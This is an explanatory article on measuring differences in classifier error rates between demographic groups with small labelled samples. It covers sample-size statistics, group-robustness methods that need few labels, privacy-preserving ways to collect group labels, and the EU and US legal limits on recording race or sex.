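A company that can't record every customer's race or gender may still manage to record it for a few hundred people. If the company also has the model's prediction and the correct answer for each of them, it can measure the gap in error rates between groups directly, instead of only narrowing the gap to a range. The sample can also show which group a blind correction helped and which settings work best for the worst-served group.

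### How precisely a sample measures the gap

Suppose a company samples n people at random from each group in the patient example and finds error rates of 5% and 26%. The usual 95% confidence interval for the gap is

0.26 − 0.05 ± 1.96 · √(0.05 · 0.95/n + 0.26 · 0.74/n).

With 100 people per group, the square root is 0.049 and the margin is 9.6 percentage points. The margin falls to 3.0 points with 1,000 per group. The second row of the table shows the same calculation for a much smaller gap.

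| Error rates | Gap | 95% interval, 100 people per group | 95% interval, 1,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 26% | 21 points | 11.4 to 30.6 | 18.0 to 24.0 |
| 5% and 8% | 3 points | −3.8 to 9.8 | 0.8 to 5.2 |

A sample of a hundred people per group is enough to detect a large gap between groups, but not to tell which group the model serves worse when the gap is small.

A gap in false negative rates is harder to measure because only ill patients count toward those rates. Half the patients in each group are ill, so 100 people per group include only 50 who are ill. The gap would be 31 points, with an interval from about 16 to 46.

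Finding enough people from a small group can require a much larger sample. Group B is a fifth of the patients, so a random sample needs about 500 people to include 100 of its members. For a group that is 2% of the population, the sample needs about 5,000.

### Checking which group a correction helped

In the earlier example, two corrections had identical losses, but one detected 20 more ill patients in group A and the other 20 more in group B. With labels for 100 people per group, the client could run both corrections on the same people. The first would fix two or three errors, all in group A, and the second would fix about ten, all in group B.

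If a correction were equally likely to help or harm members of group B, ten changes would all go in the same direction only about one time in 500. The sample is therefore easily large enough to show which correction is better, but its estimate of the remaining gap is still imprecise, at 11 points plus or minus 8.4.

Trying many corrections on one small sample also makes the best one look more accurate than it is. Suppose 20 corrections all have a true error rate of 26% in group B and make their mistakes independently. On a sample of 100 people from group B, the best of them will appear to have an error rate of about 18%, just by luck. The company should set aside some labelled people and use them only to measure the correction it finally selects.

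### How many labels the methods need

Just Train Twice needs group labels to choose its settings. To test how few labels are enough, Liu and colleagues reduced the labelled validation set to a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth of its original size. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) repeats the test with a method that uses half of the labelled examples to retrain the last layer and the other half to choose settings. It also lists results for SSA, which learns to predict the missing group labels from the known ones.

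Worst-group accuracy, in per cent:

| Dataset | Images with group labels | Just Train Twice | SSA | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,199 | 86.7 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Waterbirds | 240 | 84.0 | 88.9 | 90.4 |
| Waterbirds | 120 | 86.9 | 88.9 | 88.2 |
| Waterbirds | 60 | 76.0 | 87.1 | 87.8 |
| CelebA | 19,867 | 81.1 | 89.8 | 88.5 |
| CelebA | 3,973 | 81.1 | 88.9 | 89.6 |
| CelebA | 1,987 | 81.1 | 90.0 | 87.6 |
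| CelebA | 993 | 82.2 | 86.7 | 87.3 |

(Liu and colleagues' caption places the drop to 76.0% on CelebA, but their own figures show it on Waterbirds.)

Just Train Twice reached 76.0% when Liu and colleagues chose its settings using only 60 labelled images, compared with 62.5% when they chose them by average accuracy. On CelebA, the smallest labelled set contained only about nine blond men. That gives a very rough estimate of accuracy, but it may be enough to reject settings that misclassify most blond men.

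The total number of labels is less informative than the number from the smallest group. The Waterbirds validation set has an unusually large share of waterbirds on land, so 60 of its images include about seven. A random sample from the training set would need about 600 images to include as many. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained the last layer on a random tenth of the training data, worst-group accuracy was 83.5%, and it varied considerably between runs. They couldn't run the test with a twentieth because the sample contained no examples of the smallest group. On CivilComments, labels for a twentieth of the training data produced no improvement over ordinary training, while labels for a tenth raised worst-group accuracy from 63.2% to 68.7%. (In these tests they also had group labels for the whole validation set, which they used to choose the model.)

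Nguyen and colleagues suggest using the outcome labels to decide whose group to record. On CelebA, for example, recording gender only for blond people would yield about seven times as many blond men per gender label as recording it for a random sample.

When few examples have group labels, training on those alone can also produce a worse model than ordinary training on the full dataset. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) kept the group labels for about 10% of the training data. On Waterbirds, this left 508 images with group labels, five of them from the smallest group. Group DRO trained on those images alone had a minority-group accuracy of 44%, compared with 60% for ordinary training on all 4,795 images.

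Lokhande and colleagues' method trains on all the examples, with or without group labels. Among the ways to assign the unlabelled examples to groups, it considers those consistent with the known labels and the groups' approximate sizes, and minimises the loss under the worst one. This raised accuracy to 65% on Waterbirds, still far below the 83% for Group DRO with every group label. On CelebA, the method reached 49%, compared with 45% for ordinary training and 80% with every group label.

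Scarce group labels seem to work better for adjusting a trained model than for training one. Nguyen and colleagues had group labels for 30% of the Waterbirds training data. Using them to retrain the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 79.8% for retraining the whole network. A black-box correction also leaves the original model in place and fits relatively few parameters, so it should benefit in the same way.

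Xian and colleagues' 2025 correction for closed language models worked well with fewer than 1,000 labelled people. In the 2026 *ShakyPrepend* experiments, however, 260 training examples were too few to choose settings reliably. A few hundred labels can be enough to choose between very different corrections, but making fine adjustments requires more.

### Collecting labels without handing them over

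The company that corrects a model needs error rates by group. Someone else can calculate those, so the company doesn't have to see anyone's group label.

A voluntary survey run by an outside organisation is the simplest arrangement. In 2022, Instagram began asking some US users to take an optional survey about their race or ethnicity, with the polling company YouGov collecting the answers. Instagram's owner, Meta, said it would receive only combined results, so it could compare how its systems treated different groups without learning any individual's answer.

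A trusted third party can also hold or create the group labels. The client sends it the model's predictions and the correct answers under random identifiers, and receives error rates by group. The client learns only these rates, but the third party can see each person's group and result.

Since 2020, Airbnb has divided the information differently in Project Lighthouse, which measures discrimination against guests in the United States. An outside partner, which does not see whether bookings succeeded, records the race that people would probably perceive from guests' first names and profile photographs. Airbnb then matches the labels to booking records from which it has removed identifying details. For 2021, it reported that guests perceived as Black succeeded in 91.4% of booking attempts, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white. Perceived race suits this purpose because hosts see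 the same names and photographs, but it would be less suitable for auditing a model that predicts income from tabular data.

Encrypted computation removes the need to trust one organisation with all the labels. One version, called secret sharing, splits each label into random-looking numbers and gives them to separate organisations. Suppose the label is 1 for members of group B and 0 for everyone else, and the two parts must add up to the label after discarding multiples of 1,000. The model has misclassified three people:

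| Person | Label | Part held by organisation 1 | Part held by organisation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 734 | 267 |
| Second | 0 | 415 | 585 |
| Third | 1 | 82 | 919 |
| Total, without multiples of 1,000 | 2 | 231 | 771 |

The client tells both organisations which records contain errors. Each adds up its own column for those records and returns the total. The client adds 231 and 771, subtracts 1,000 and learns that two of the errors were in group B. Neither organisation can work out anyone's label unless they combine their parts. Instagram's survey uses this kind of arrangement, in which several research institutions hold parts of the encrypted answers.

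The totals can still reveal a person's group. A client that asks for the number of group B members among 50 errors, and then among 49 of the same 50, learns the group of the remaining person. The organisations therefore have to refuse very similar requests or add a little random noise to the totals.

### European law

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Processing of special categories of personal data* (2016), prohibits processing data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin or that concern health, religion, sexual orientation and several other subjects. Exceptions include explicit consent and a substantial public interest recognised in law. Gender and age aren't on the list, so a company can record them under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

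Article 9 applies to whoever processes the data, including a client that only queries another firm's model. It covers data "revealing" racial origin, which may include race inferred from names and addresses.

The EU's AI Act originally gave only providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using such data to correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that provision with a new Article 4a. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and extends the legal basis to other AI systems and models, and to *deployers* as well as providers. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its authority, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A client that queries a vendor's model to make decisions about its own customers should meet that definition, even without access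 to the weights.

The conditions are demanding. Processing must be strictly necessary, and the company must:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective;
- use pseudonyms, limit reuse and control who has access;
- keep other parties from receiving or accessing the sensitive data;
- delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends;
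- record why it needed the data.

A client could use the results on partial identification to argue that collecting group labels is necessary. But deleting the labels makes later checks harder, because the client may have to collect new ones if the vendor updates its model.

The ban on access by other parties also prevents a client that relies on Article 4a from sending its labels to an outside auditor. The auditor could instead collect labels itself with people's explicit consent and give the client only the error rates. It is less clear whether giving encrypted parts of a label to separate organisations counts as transmitting the label.

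Article 4a gives permission to deployers, and to providers of systems that aren't high-risk, but doesn't require them to test for bias. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still before EU lawmakers in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### US credit law

US lenders face a more direct restriction. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally prohibits creditors from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Exceptions include certain home loans, for which lenders must collect some of this information (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau [CFPB], 2017).

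Another exception allows a lender to collect the data for a self-test, a study of its own compliance with the Act. The Federal Reserve Board's 2003 rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity*, created this exception but kept the general prohibition for other loans. The lender has to tell applicants that answering is optional. A car-loan company could therefore collect a labelled sample if the study qualifies as a self-test.

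The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule effective 21 July 2026, rejects liability under the Act for neutral policies that merely have unequal effects. Lenders may therefore find it harder to present a study of error gaps as a test of compliance, and they have less reason to look for such gaps. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that courts may not accept the bureau's interpretation. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on whether the Act allows claims based on unequal effects, although it has allowed them under the Fair Housing Act.

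Regulation B applies to creditors, so a lender can't avoid it by using another firm's model. A vendor that supplies scores but takes no part in credit decisions may not be covered. The regulation doesn't restrict clients that use classifiers for other purposes, such as medical screening.

### The dispute over collecting the data

The argument for collecting group labels is that discrimination is hard to detect or correct without knowing whom it affects. EU lawmakers accepted this when they described detecting and correcting bias as a substantial public interest. Their example was a scoring tool for public permits that could keep some groups from getting services.

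The opposing concern is that a record made to protect people can also be used against them. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities said that processing sensitive data to correct bias should still be allowed only when strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards, as National Law Review reports. The European Commission had proposed a looser test, but lawmakers restored the strict one, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

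Guessing the labels doesn't avoid the objection. Lokhande and colleagues chose not to guess each person's group, partly because someone could misuse the guesses.

The strength of the privacy objection depends on how many people must disclose their group and who sees the answers. Asking a few hundred volunteers through an outside organisation that returns only totals is much easier to justify than adding a race column to a customer database. But measuring error rates for small groups, which need the most protection, requires asking the most people.

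Mistrust can also distort the measurement. Wang and colleagues note that job applicants may withhold their gender in fields dominated by the opposite sex because they fear discrimination. Suppose misclassified patients in group B are half as likely to answer a survey as the rest of the group. Group B's measured error rate would then be about 15% instead of 26%. If misclassified patients in group A were as likely to answer as the rest of their group, the measured gap would be 10 points instead of 21. With 1,000 respondents per group, the confidence interval would run from about 7 to 13 points and exclude the true gap.
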